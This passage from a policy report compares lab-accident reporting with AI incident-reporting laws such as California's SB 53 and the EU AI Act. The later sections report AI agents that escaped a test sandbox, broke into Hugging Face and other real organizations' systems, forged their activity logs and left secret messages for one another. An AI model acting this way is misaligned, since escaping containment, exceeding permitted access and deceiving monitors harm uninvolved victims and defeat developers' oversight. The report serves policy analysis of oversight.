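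A far larger leak occurred in July and August 2019, when a plant in Lanzhou that made *Brucella* vaccine for animals used expired disinfectant to treat its exhaust, and the wind carried live bacteria over the neighborhood. Nobody noticed until November, when students at a nearby veterinary institute tested positive. The news became public in early December, and officials traced the infections to the factory later that month. In September 2020 the city announced that 3,245 people had tested positive. Brucellosis is easier to cure when treated early, so the delay probably prolonged the illness of an unknown number of people.

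In January 2014, a CDC laboratory accidentally contaminated a sample of a mild bird flu virus with H5N1, a type that has killed about half the people known to have caught it. The CDC then sent the sample to a government poultry laboratory in Georgia. Staff at both laboratories believed they had the mild virus until chickens died in Georgia and the researchers there investigated.

The same kind of mistake can follow a failed attempt to kill a pathogen. Researchers often inactivate a microbe, destroying its ability to cause disease while preserving the features they want to study. They can then work on it with lighter precautions or send it to colleagues. If some of the microbes survive, the recipients will handle a live pathogen with no reason to suspect it.

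GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) tried to count failed inactivations of select agents between 2003 and 2015. The Federal Select Agent Program knew of 10 incidents, and GAO found 11 more. The counts differed partly because the program's reporting form did not require laboratories to identify a failed inactivation, which made these incidents hard to pick out. GAO considers the true total unknown. The 21 cases include only failures that someone noticed, and a failure can easily go unnoticed if the recipient stays healthy and never tries to grow the sample.

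GAO also found that the program treated these incidents inconsistently. The program referred some for investigation and possible penalties, but not two that occurred in 2014 at HHS, the department that helps run it. The agencies agreed to GAO's recommendations, which included revising the form and writing consistent enforcement criteria.

### Accidents that workers keep to themselves

Researchers can estimate how many accidents workers fail to report by asking the workers privately and comparing their answers with the official record. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals*, a Brazilian study, did this at one institute of the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation. Workers described 29 accidents in a questionnaire, but the institute had official reports of only 16, leaving 45 percent unreported.

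*Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya* reports a survey of 116 laboratory staff in health facilities. Of these, 89 had experienced an incident, and 63 percent of those 89 had reported it. The others may not have been concealing anything, since only 22 percent of the staff surveyed worked somewhere with a system for reporting occupational exposures.

Both studies were small and depended on people's memories. They also counted falls and burns along with exposures to germs, and the Kenyan laboratories mostly served patients rather than research, so neither result applies directly to a BSL-3 laboratory in the United States. But the odds that Kenyan staff reported an incident were about three times as high for injuries from needles or other sharp objects as for other incidents, so staff may be most likely to report the most dangerous accidents.

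Manheim's survey covered research laboratories more directly. In the week of January 13, 2020, he sent a questionnaire to the mailing list of ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals. Sixty biosafety officers completed it, 41 of whom were responsible for at least one BSL-3 laboratory. Forty-nine agreed that workers understood that reporting protected their own health, and 49 said that workers also had reasons not to report, such as fear of losing their jobs or funding.

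One officer guessed that workers at their institution reported much less than 5 percent of near misses, but perhaps more than 95 percent of incidents involving the most dangerous pathogens. This is a single guess, though it fits the Kenyan pattern. Only two of the 60 officers said the law required them to report near misses, and four said they kept no records of them.

The survey measures what biosafety officers believe about their colleagues, and officers cannot count accidents that nobody told them about. Manheim estimates that only about 9 percent of the people he hoped to reach replied. Most respondents who named their country were in the United States. No respondent reported being responsible for a BSL-4 laboratory, although seven left that question blank, and Manheim suspects that some did so deliberately. He points out that the most careless laboratories are the least likely to employ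 someone who answers such a survey. If so, the real situation may be worse than the answers suggest.

Whole laboratories, as well as junior staff who fear for their jobs, can keep quiet about accidents. When the poultry researchers told CDC's flu laboratory about the H5N1 in late May 2014, the laboratory did not promptly tell the agency's leaders. They learned of it about six weeks later and told the public on July 11. Nobody is known to have caught the virus. But CDC had spent June investigating another accident, in which it had potentially exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax, and its leaders could not ask whether the two accidents had a common cause because they did not yet know about the H5N1.

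### Reports that never reach the public

Most laboratories have an internal reporting system. Of the officers Manheim surveyed, 97 percent said their laboratories required workers to report exposure to at least some pathogens, but 63 percent said the reports usually stayed inside the institution. Among the 41 with BSL-3 laboratories, 14 sent reports to a national agency and 12 to a state or local one. These last two numbers may be too low, because some officers may have been thinking only of routine incidents. Gaps in the US rules also mean that keeping a report inside the institution is often legal.

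Texas A&M University broke the law by failing to report a laboratory infection promptly. In February 2006, a researcher there was infected with *Brucella*, then a federally regulated "select agent", while cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne bacteria. A professor at the university had invented the chamber, which was supposed to be foolproof. The university did not tell the CDC until April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, had asked for its records. The CDC suspended the university's work with select agents, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

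According to Manheim and Lewis, the same chamber was involved in exposures to other pathogens at two more universities in 2006. If those exposures came after the February infection, a prompt warning from Texas might have prevented them.

An incident at the University of Wisconsin led to a dispute over whether it was reportable. On December 9, 2019, a hose supplying filtered air to a trainee's protective hood came loose in a laboratory studying modified H5N1 viruses in ferrets. The university concluded that the trainee had not been exposed, and told NIH about the incident two months later. The public learned of it in April 2023, when the journalist Alison Young described it in *USA Today* and in a book about laboratory accidents.

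The trainee did not fall ill, so the delay caused no known harm. But the university made its decision before anyone could have been sure the trainee would stay well. The St. Louis student infected with chikungunya also seemed unharmed at first. Outside experts could have questioned the university's decision in the first few days, when quarantine might still have mattered, but by February they could only review the paperwork.

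The Soviet Union concealed a deadly anthrax leak from a secret biological weapons plant in Sverdlovsk. In April 1979, workers removed a filter for cleaning, and because of a misunderstanding the plant ran without it. Spores drifted over part of the city. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* puts the death toll at 66 to 300. The authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat.

Residents therefore knew that people were dying of anthrax but not that the victims had inhaled it. Western newspapers reported on the outbreak in 1980, and US intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident. The Soviet explanation persuaded some Western scientists because people do catch anthrax from infected animals. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that most of the victims had lived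 or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Some people probably died because of this delay. Anthrax spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before causing illness, and antibiotics usually prevent the disease if people take them before symptoms appear. Doctors could have treated everyone in that strip if the military had told them at once where the spores had gone. Health workers handed out antibiotics and vaccinated residents later in April, but by then many of the victims were already ill or dead.

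### The death in Irkutsk

Russia's handling of a recent death has reminded people of Sverdlovsk, although the evidence is much less clear. Darya Shipilova, 28, worked at an institute in Irkutsk that studies plague. She entered hospital on September 29, 2026, and died overnight on October 1–2, according to Meduza's *A 28-year-old plague researcher died in Russia* (2026), a translation of an investigation by the news outlet People of Baikal. The authorities isolated about 200 of her contacts and quarantined the hospital. The regional governor said the reason was "a particularly dangerous infection".

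News outlets and social media users soon reported that she had caught pneumonic plague at work. This form of plague infects the lungs, spreads through coughing, and is usually fatal without prompt treatment. Pro-government outlets then deleted their reports. Workers in gas masks disinfected the building where she had lived, and one of them told a neighbor that they were spraying for cockroaches.

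Officials denied that an employee of a Russian plague research institute had died of plague. They attributed her death to "pneumonia of unknown origin" and rejected reports of a laboratory accident (CBS News' *Russia plays down plague fears and denies lab accident* (2026)). The health agency said it had finished monitoring her contacts and had found no dangerous pathogens and no second case (Kommersant's *Роспотребнадзор* (2026)). On October 8 the governor called the illness community-acquired pneumonia, the ordinary kind caught outside hospitals (Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026)).

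Much of what happened fits this account. Any competent health agency would isolate the contacts of a plague researcher with severe pneumonia before it had her test results, so the quarantine does not show that she had plague. WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026) relays Russia's statement that she and all her contacts tested negative for the dangerous pathogens covered by the tests, and that none of the contacts developed symptoms. Pneumonic plague usually appears within a few days, so the fact that about 200 contacts stayed healthy is evidence against it, though preventive antibiotics could also have kept them well. Experts quoted in Radio Svoboda's *Версия с разбитой пробиркой маловероятна* ("The version with the broken test tube is unlikely") doubted the popular explanation that she might have been infected when a test tube broke.

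The official account still gives no diagnosis for the lab worker who died. Young (2026), in *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague*, found that a D. N. Shipilova from the institute had co-written research on the plague bacterium earlier in the year. That makes an infection at work possible, though the bacterium also occurs naturally in the region. WHO first heard of the death from the media and had to ask Russia to confirm it. According to ABC News' *Mystery surrounds young worker's death at Russia lab studying severe diseases* (2026), Russia had reported more than 5,500 tests by October 10, but WHO said that day that it still did not know the cause and needed more clinical and laboratory information.

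No one is known to have fallen ill because of the lack of information. But if Shipilova did have plague, any contact the authorities failed to trace would have needed to know within days. Russia could settle much of the doubt by letting an independent laboratory test samples from her body. Until someone confirms a diagnosis, her death should not be listed as a laboratory accident or a false alarm.

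### Why a higher count may be good news

As with pilots' reports to NASA, a rising count of reported accidents can mean more accidents or more openness about them. Suppose a laboratory has 20 accidents one year and its workers report a quarter of them. The next year it has 12 accidents, and the workers, who now trust the system, report three-quarters. The count rises from five to nine, although the laboratory has become safer.

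Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) note in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that some US institutions hesitate to share their incident data because there is no standard definition of a reportable incident, and no institution wants to look unsafe for having reported more than others.

Changes in definition can also mislead. The select agent program recorded 199 potential exposures in 2015 and received 273 release reports in 2024. These figures do not measure the same thing, because releases include escapes that exposed nobody, so the apparent increase of more than a third is not a like-for-like comparison. The program's totals are not comparable with NIH's either. According to an analysis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, NIH's reports include spills inside a BSL-3 laboratory's biosafety cabinet, which the select agent program does not count.

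Canada's single national system gives better figures, including an exposure rate. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) counted 40 confirmed exposures, or 38 per 1,000 licenses. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) counted 207 incident reports from laboratories and 63 confirmed exposures, which affected 85 people. Three people had confirmed infections. The rate rose to 60 per 1,000 licenses, compared with an average of about 55 from 2016 to 2022.

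The number of laboratory incidents reported in Canada rose sharply in 2023. Nafees and colleagues suggest that the main reason may be the end of the pandemic, which had reduced the number of people at work and changed what laboratories did. Another reason is that inspectors visiting a site found unreported exposures going back to 2016. The government counts incidents in the year it receives the report, so the inspection improved the records but raised the 2023 total, which made laboratories look less safe.

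The Canadian data also show how hard it is to compare different kinds of laboratories. Private companies held about half of the licenses in 2023 but reported only 4 of the 63 exposures. Universities held a fifth of the licenses and reported 32 exposures, about 20 times as many per license as companies. Companies may be more careful, do less hazardous work or report less of what goes wrong. A university may also cover many laboratories with one license. The government says it does not know how many exposures go unreported, so nobody can yet tell which of these explains the difference.

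Worldwide totals are even less reliable. Blacksell and colleagues reviewed published reports of laboratory infections and escapes from 2000 to 2021 in *The Lancet Microbe* (2024). *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a review from September 2026, says they found 309 cases involving 51 pathogens, and eight deaths. That is an average of 14 cases a year worldwide. Canada, with about half a percent of the world's population, confirmed three infections in 2023. One year in one country is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that most laboratory infections never appear in a journal.

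Manheim and Lewis list 71 events, of which an earlier search of the medical literature had found only three. The others came from government reports, news articles and records requests. Many of the events with known details date from 2003 to 2006, the years covered by the Sunshine Project's requests to US universities. A map or timeline of these events would therefore mostly show where and when somebody had requested records. It would make the United States look unusually dangerous, partly because US law lets people request such records.

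Medical records can reveal many infections that published reports miss. A study of the US biological weapons program found 423 infections between 1943 and 1969, more than the *Lancet Microbe* review found worldwide over 22 years. The program mostly predated modern safety equipment, so its workers were in much greater danger. But the study also drew on the workers' medical files, whereas a review of journals finds only the cases that someone chose to publish.

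Without reliable counts, US officials had to decide whether some research on flu and coronaviruses was safe enough without knowing how often accidents happened. After the government paused funding for this research in 2014, NIH hired Ritterson and Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, to calculate how likely an accident was. The firm could estimate only whether some experiments were riskier than others. It found just one set of measurements of human error from biological laboratories and had to borrow most of its error rates from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace.

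Regulators need more reports, but they also need evidence that doesn't depend on workers' willingness to speak. Inspectors can compare clinic records with incident reports, and laboratories can regularly test the blood of workers who handle dangerous pathogens. If reports rise while these checks reveal fewer unreported accidents, workers are probably becoming more open, but if reports and unreported accidents both rise, the laboratory may be getting more dangerous.

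## The critical safety incident: what AI law makes reportable

Biological laboratories fail to report many accidents that the rules cover. US law covers so few kinds of AI incident that companies could comply fully and still leave most of their incidents unreported. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, was the first state law to require frontier developers to report incidents. New York and Illinois have since adopted its definition of a critical safety incident, while the European Union has its own, broader definition.

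### California's four categories

Two of the four categories in SB 53 depend on the idea of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to AGORA's copy of the text. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
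- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The table gives the four categories with invented examples. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| Category | Probably reportable | Probably not reportable |
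|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | Thieves use a stolen model in an attack that injures someone | Thieves copy the weights and nobody has been hurt so far |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | A model's unsupervised cyberattack destroys $2 billion of property | The same attack destroys $900 million of property |
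| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | An escaped agent disables hospital equipment and a patient dies | An escaped agent spends a month on other companies' computers |
| Deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | During routine work, a model forges its logs to hide an attack on a power grid | A model forges its logs in a test of whether it would do so |

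SB 53 is surprisingly lenient about theft. An AI company that knows thieves have copied its best model has no duty under the law to tell the state until somebody is hurt, and even then it would have to connect the injury to the stolen copy, which it can no longer monitor. By comparison, a laboratory that cannot find a vial of anthrax must tell the authorities immediately, before it knows whether anyone took the vial.

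### What the state receives

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour deadline gives little protection against a first injury, because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose an escaped agent is tampering with the controls of a water plant but has not yet hurt anyone. Unless the agent also deceived its developer, the event fits none of the four categories, and SB 53 does not require the developer to warn anyone. A responsible company would call the plant anyway, but one that feared a lawsuit might wait for legal advice first.

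The report can be very short. The reporting section of the law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not require the cause, the remedy or the names of the victims. A nuclear plant's written report, by contrast, must give the cause of each failure and the model number of each broken part. An AI developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

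Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes an online portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's. The attorney general or Cal OES may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Nobody can obtain a report through a public-records request.

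Starting in 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary for the legislature and the governor, with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The summary will probably contain little detail, because only a handful of companies train models above the law's computing threshold. If one of them had reported a single incident, almost any detail would identify the company. The office could avoid identifying it by giving only a total, as the select agent program does for laboratories.

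Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state might learn of a worrying event this way even if it was not a critical safety incident. But these summaries are also confidential, and the law does not require a company to mention any particular event in them.

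### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) notes that both define a critical safety incident in the same words as California. An event outside one state's definition is therefore outside all three.

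New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours. If a developer discovered a critical safety incident at noon on Monday, January 4, 2027, its report would be due in New York by noon on Thursday, January 7, and in California by January 19. A developer active in both states would presumably write the report once, so New York's deadline may in practice become the national one.

The laws also differ in how they treat an employee who thinks the company should have reported an incident. SB 53 protects certain employees who raise such concerns with the authorities. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington think tank, finds whistleblower protections in most of them but not in the RAISE Act. Illinois will instead require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might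 find an unreported incident, though possibly not until a year later.

### Europe's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a "serious incident" as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. One death is enough, far below California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. An AI system that illegally rejected women's job applications could also cause a serious incident without physically hurting anyone.

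Article 73 of the act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices, to report serious incidents to the national regulator in the country where the incident happened. This duty does not yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

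Since August 2025, a separate duty has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national regulators. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The act does not specify how many days count as "undue delay", but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) does. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but must still obey the act.

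| Event | High-risk systems, under Article 73 | Most capable models, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | No separate clock | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 for widespread breaches | 15 days |

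These are deadlines for a first report, which may be incomplete. Under the code, a company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must describe the chain of events, analyze the root cause, and include relevant data on near misses. California requires far less.

The European public is no better informed, though, because the act binds regulators to confidentiality and neither the act nor the code requires anyone to publish an incident report. The Commission may share confidential information with governments outside the EU that have a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision, since European officials may soon know more than American officials about some incidents at American companies.

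### Testing the law on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. The agents in the test ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated set of computers whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

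The agents found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might hold the test answers, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. The two companies later chose to disclose the break-in.

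The break-in closely resembled the kind of cyberattack the law's drafters feared, since models that had evaded their developer's control carried it out without human oversight. But it doesn't fall under any of the three categories that require harm, because it injured nobody and, as far as anyone has reported, caused nothing close to $1 billion in damage.

That leaves the deception category, and the break-in must satisfy every part of it.

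The deception requirement is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable whether the agents had done this. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they could also be seen as using every available means to solve the task they had been given, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

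The evidence became stronger in late August, when the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. The agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A forged log is a clear example of a deceptive technique because it misleads the people who rely on it. This is true even if, as a lawyer for OpenAI could argue, the agents forged the logs to score well on the test rather than to defeat the company's monitoring.

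To be reportable, the deception must have happened "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, so the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena point out that, as far as they know, the company had not planned for an attack on a real business, let alone designed the test to provoke one. The exclusion therefore probably does not apply, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

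Some such exclusion makes sense. Developers deliberately try to make their models misbehave to find and fix problems before release, and they might test less if they had to report every time they succeeded. But a test is no longer a controlled experiment once the model attacks someone who never agreed to take part.

Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. The attack cost little and hurt no one, so it fell far short of an event with 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Agents that can hack on their own make such an event more likely, but so do most improvements in AI. If any increase in capability were enough, this requirement would exclude almost nothing.

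A good argument on the other side is that the law requires a demonstration of increased risk, and risk can increase without any damage. OpenAI's test might have shown that its models could attack a company even if they had never left the sandbox. The escape also showed that they would do so without instructions and that OpenAI's barriers would not stop them. Both facts are relevant to estimating the chance of a much larger attack.

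The law does not define "materially increased" or give a baseline for measuring the increase. On the evidence now public, there was probably deception and the exclusion probably does not apply, so whether the incident was reportable depends on how a court would read that phrase. A cautious company would have filed a report, but a company could defend a decision not to.

The European code seems to fit better, because it lists cyberattacks among the events to report within five days. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covered the unreleased model, though the argument would be harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol once the company had released it in Europe.

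### The state's answer

If OpenAI discovered the incident by July 21, when it announced its models' role, any report to California would have been due by August 5. On August 10, a State Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He said this before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the faked logs.

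Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover several other incidents that became public over the summer, in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The law also did not cover a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Confidentiality makes compliance hard to check. If the office receives no reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies had no critical safety incidents, had some and hid them, or read the definition so narrowly that nothing qualified.

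Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the law requires a developer to report an incident only once it knows what the incident means. Someone has to study an agent's logs and instructions to decide whether it was deceptive. They also have to know how strong the sandbox was and how easily the agent could do it again to decide whether the incident demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe. A government would normally collect a report to find these things out, but SB 53 leaves the investigation to the developer, which then decides whether its own findings oblige it to tell the state.

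The student in St. Louis who grazed her finger with a contaminated needle faced the same uncertainty. Biosafety rules deal with it at the highest containment levels by making potential exposures reportable, and nuclear rules do so by covering faults that "could have" disabled a safety system. SB 53 has no equivalent for an AI system that could have caused a catastrophe but didn't.

The victim of an attack cannot easily fill the gap. Hugging Face could presumably have used the channel for members of the public, but it did not identify the attackers as OpenAI's agents when it announced the breach on July 16. Even if it had reported the breach, the office would not have had to review the report.

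A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable for incidents like the theft of a company's payroll records, which an office that watches for catastrophic risk has no particular need to know about. But the critics are asking about incidents in which the company's own model was the attacker, and a law could make companies report those without also covering payroll theft.

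State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it a strong law but doesn't regard the work as finished. He told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered the break-in.

SB 1047 set a 72-hour reporting deadline and had broader triggers, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the controls on a model. But the bill covered such events only if they "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. OpenAI could have disputed that, much as it could now dispute "materially increased catastrophic risk". Wiener is probably right that the earlier bill would have made a report more likely, but it would still have been unclear whether one was required.

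### Proposed repairs

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the attack they have publicly called for SB 53 to be tougher, according to Mission Local. The company has an interest in a clear rule that also binds its competitors. As Arnold and Llerena observe, when reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose a lot attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody is hurt. More generally, they want reporting to depend on whether an incident would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Such incidents would include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would use the narrow categories only when the state demands a more burdensome disclosure.

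"Unexpected" is also a vague trigger. A company that had predicted its agents might escape could claim that the escape was expected. A rule would be easier to apply if it depended on something engineers can check, such as whether a model reached a computer it had no permission to use. Such a rule would cover the Hugging Face break-in on the first day, without any argument about deception. Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to be able to refine the triggers themselves, because the laws would need updating as models change.

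They would require more detail as well, including:

- how difficult the sandbox was to escape
- what instructions and incentives the models had
- how long the company took to notice the breach and stop it
- whether it had seen similar incidents before
- how soon it warned the victims

SB 53 requires none of this. Even if the break-in had been reportable, OpenAI could have sent the state less than it published voluntarily.

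All this would cost companies more, and writing reports would take engineers' time away from containing the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a full account after the emergency, with periodic reports for events that need no rapid response. They would also let companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that a developer would not suffer for discovering a problem.

Arnold and Llerena think governments should share the information they receive more widely. Some state laws restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about the internal use of their models, even though national security is mainly a federal responsibility. A report about a new method of attack has little value if it stays with a state agency that can't act on it. Arnold and Llerena would let governments warn companies with the same weakness and, where appropriate, inform the public.

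On September 18, 2026, Newsom gave a state agency two months to recommend changes. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he sought advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The accompanying announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), gives the Hugging Face attack as an example. The governor's office thus treated the attack as a loss of control that the existing definition did not cover, which is consistent with what Snow had told the Assembly.

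The agency's recommendations, released on November 18, include expanded incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The announcement does not specify new triggers or deadlines. Whether the state learns of the next escape will depend on these details, because a definition that covered loss of control only after serious harm would leave the present gap in place.

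Newsom has promoted the recommendations as a blueprint for legislation (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*), but they do not change the law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*). In early December, Newsom was planning another order so that state agencies could prepare for the new bills before they pass (Wolffe, 2026, *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*).

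The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, has also advised California on how to carry out SB 53. Its report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls the law a "critical first step" and says the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report describes the sorting of incident reports as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so its advice may reach both the office that receives incident reports and a company that must file them.

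No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, as the governor's office noted in September. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by December 4: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of them is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

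SB 53 already allows for a federal reporting rule. If the rule were at least substantially equivalent to California's, the Office of Emergency Services could let developers follow it instead. The federal rule could qualify even if California received none of the reports, so the state might have to ask the federal government about an incident at a California company.

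## Voluntary disclosure: what AI companies have told the public

As far as anyone outside the state government knows, no AI break-in of 2026 came to light through a state reporting law. The companies announced most of them, one victim published its own notice, and outside researchers exposed a case that OpenAI had kept quiet about for weeks.

### The announcements of July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of the trouble behind the Hugging Face break-in to May 12, two months before the attack. That day, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately and without internet access. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet. On July 4, the agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal service,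 and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board. Their staff fixed the faults they had found, and testing resumed.

By July 11, agents from the new tests had broken into Hugging Face. The company detected the intrusion itself and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. In the notice, the company described what the intruders had accessed, advised users to replace their access tokens, and mentioned that it had informed law enforcement.

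Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alarm flagged agents on OpenAI's own network. On July 20, staff connected those agents to the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

OpenAI disclosed the incident one day after making the connection, ten days after the agents got in, and about eight weeks after its own team saw the first warning signs, so whether the disclosure was quick depends on which date one counts from. A law that required disclosure within a set time after discovery would have to define whose discovery counts.

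OpenAI also disclosed more over time. In its July 21 notice, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the signs from May. A week later, it added that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services, and that its models had entered a few more during other tests. At a security conference on August 5, its staff described the earlier message boards. In its full report on August 26, the company conceded that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post the same day it wrote that they "should have". Forlini noted that the report left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents and was less technical than the one Hugging Face had published four weeks earlier.

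On July 20, the day before it took responsibility for the attack, OpenAI had disclosed a different escape. A pre-release model had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and OpenAI had paused the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on July 23, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. It notified the organizations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. By then it had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed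 the break-in.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. A third model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

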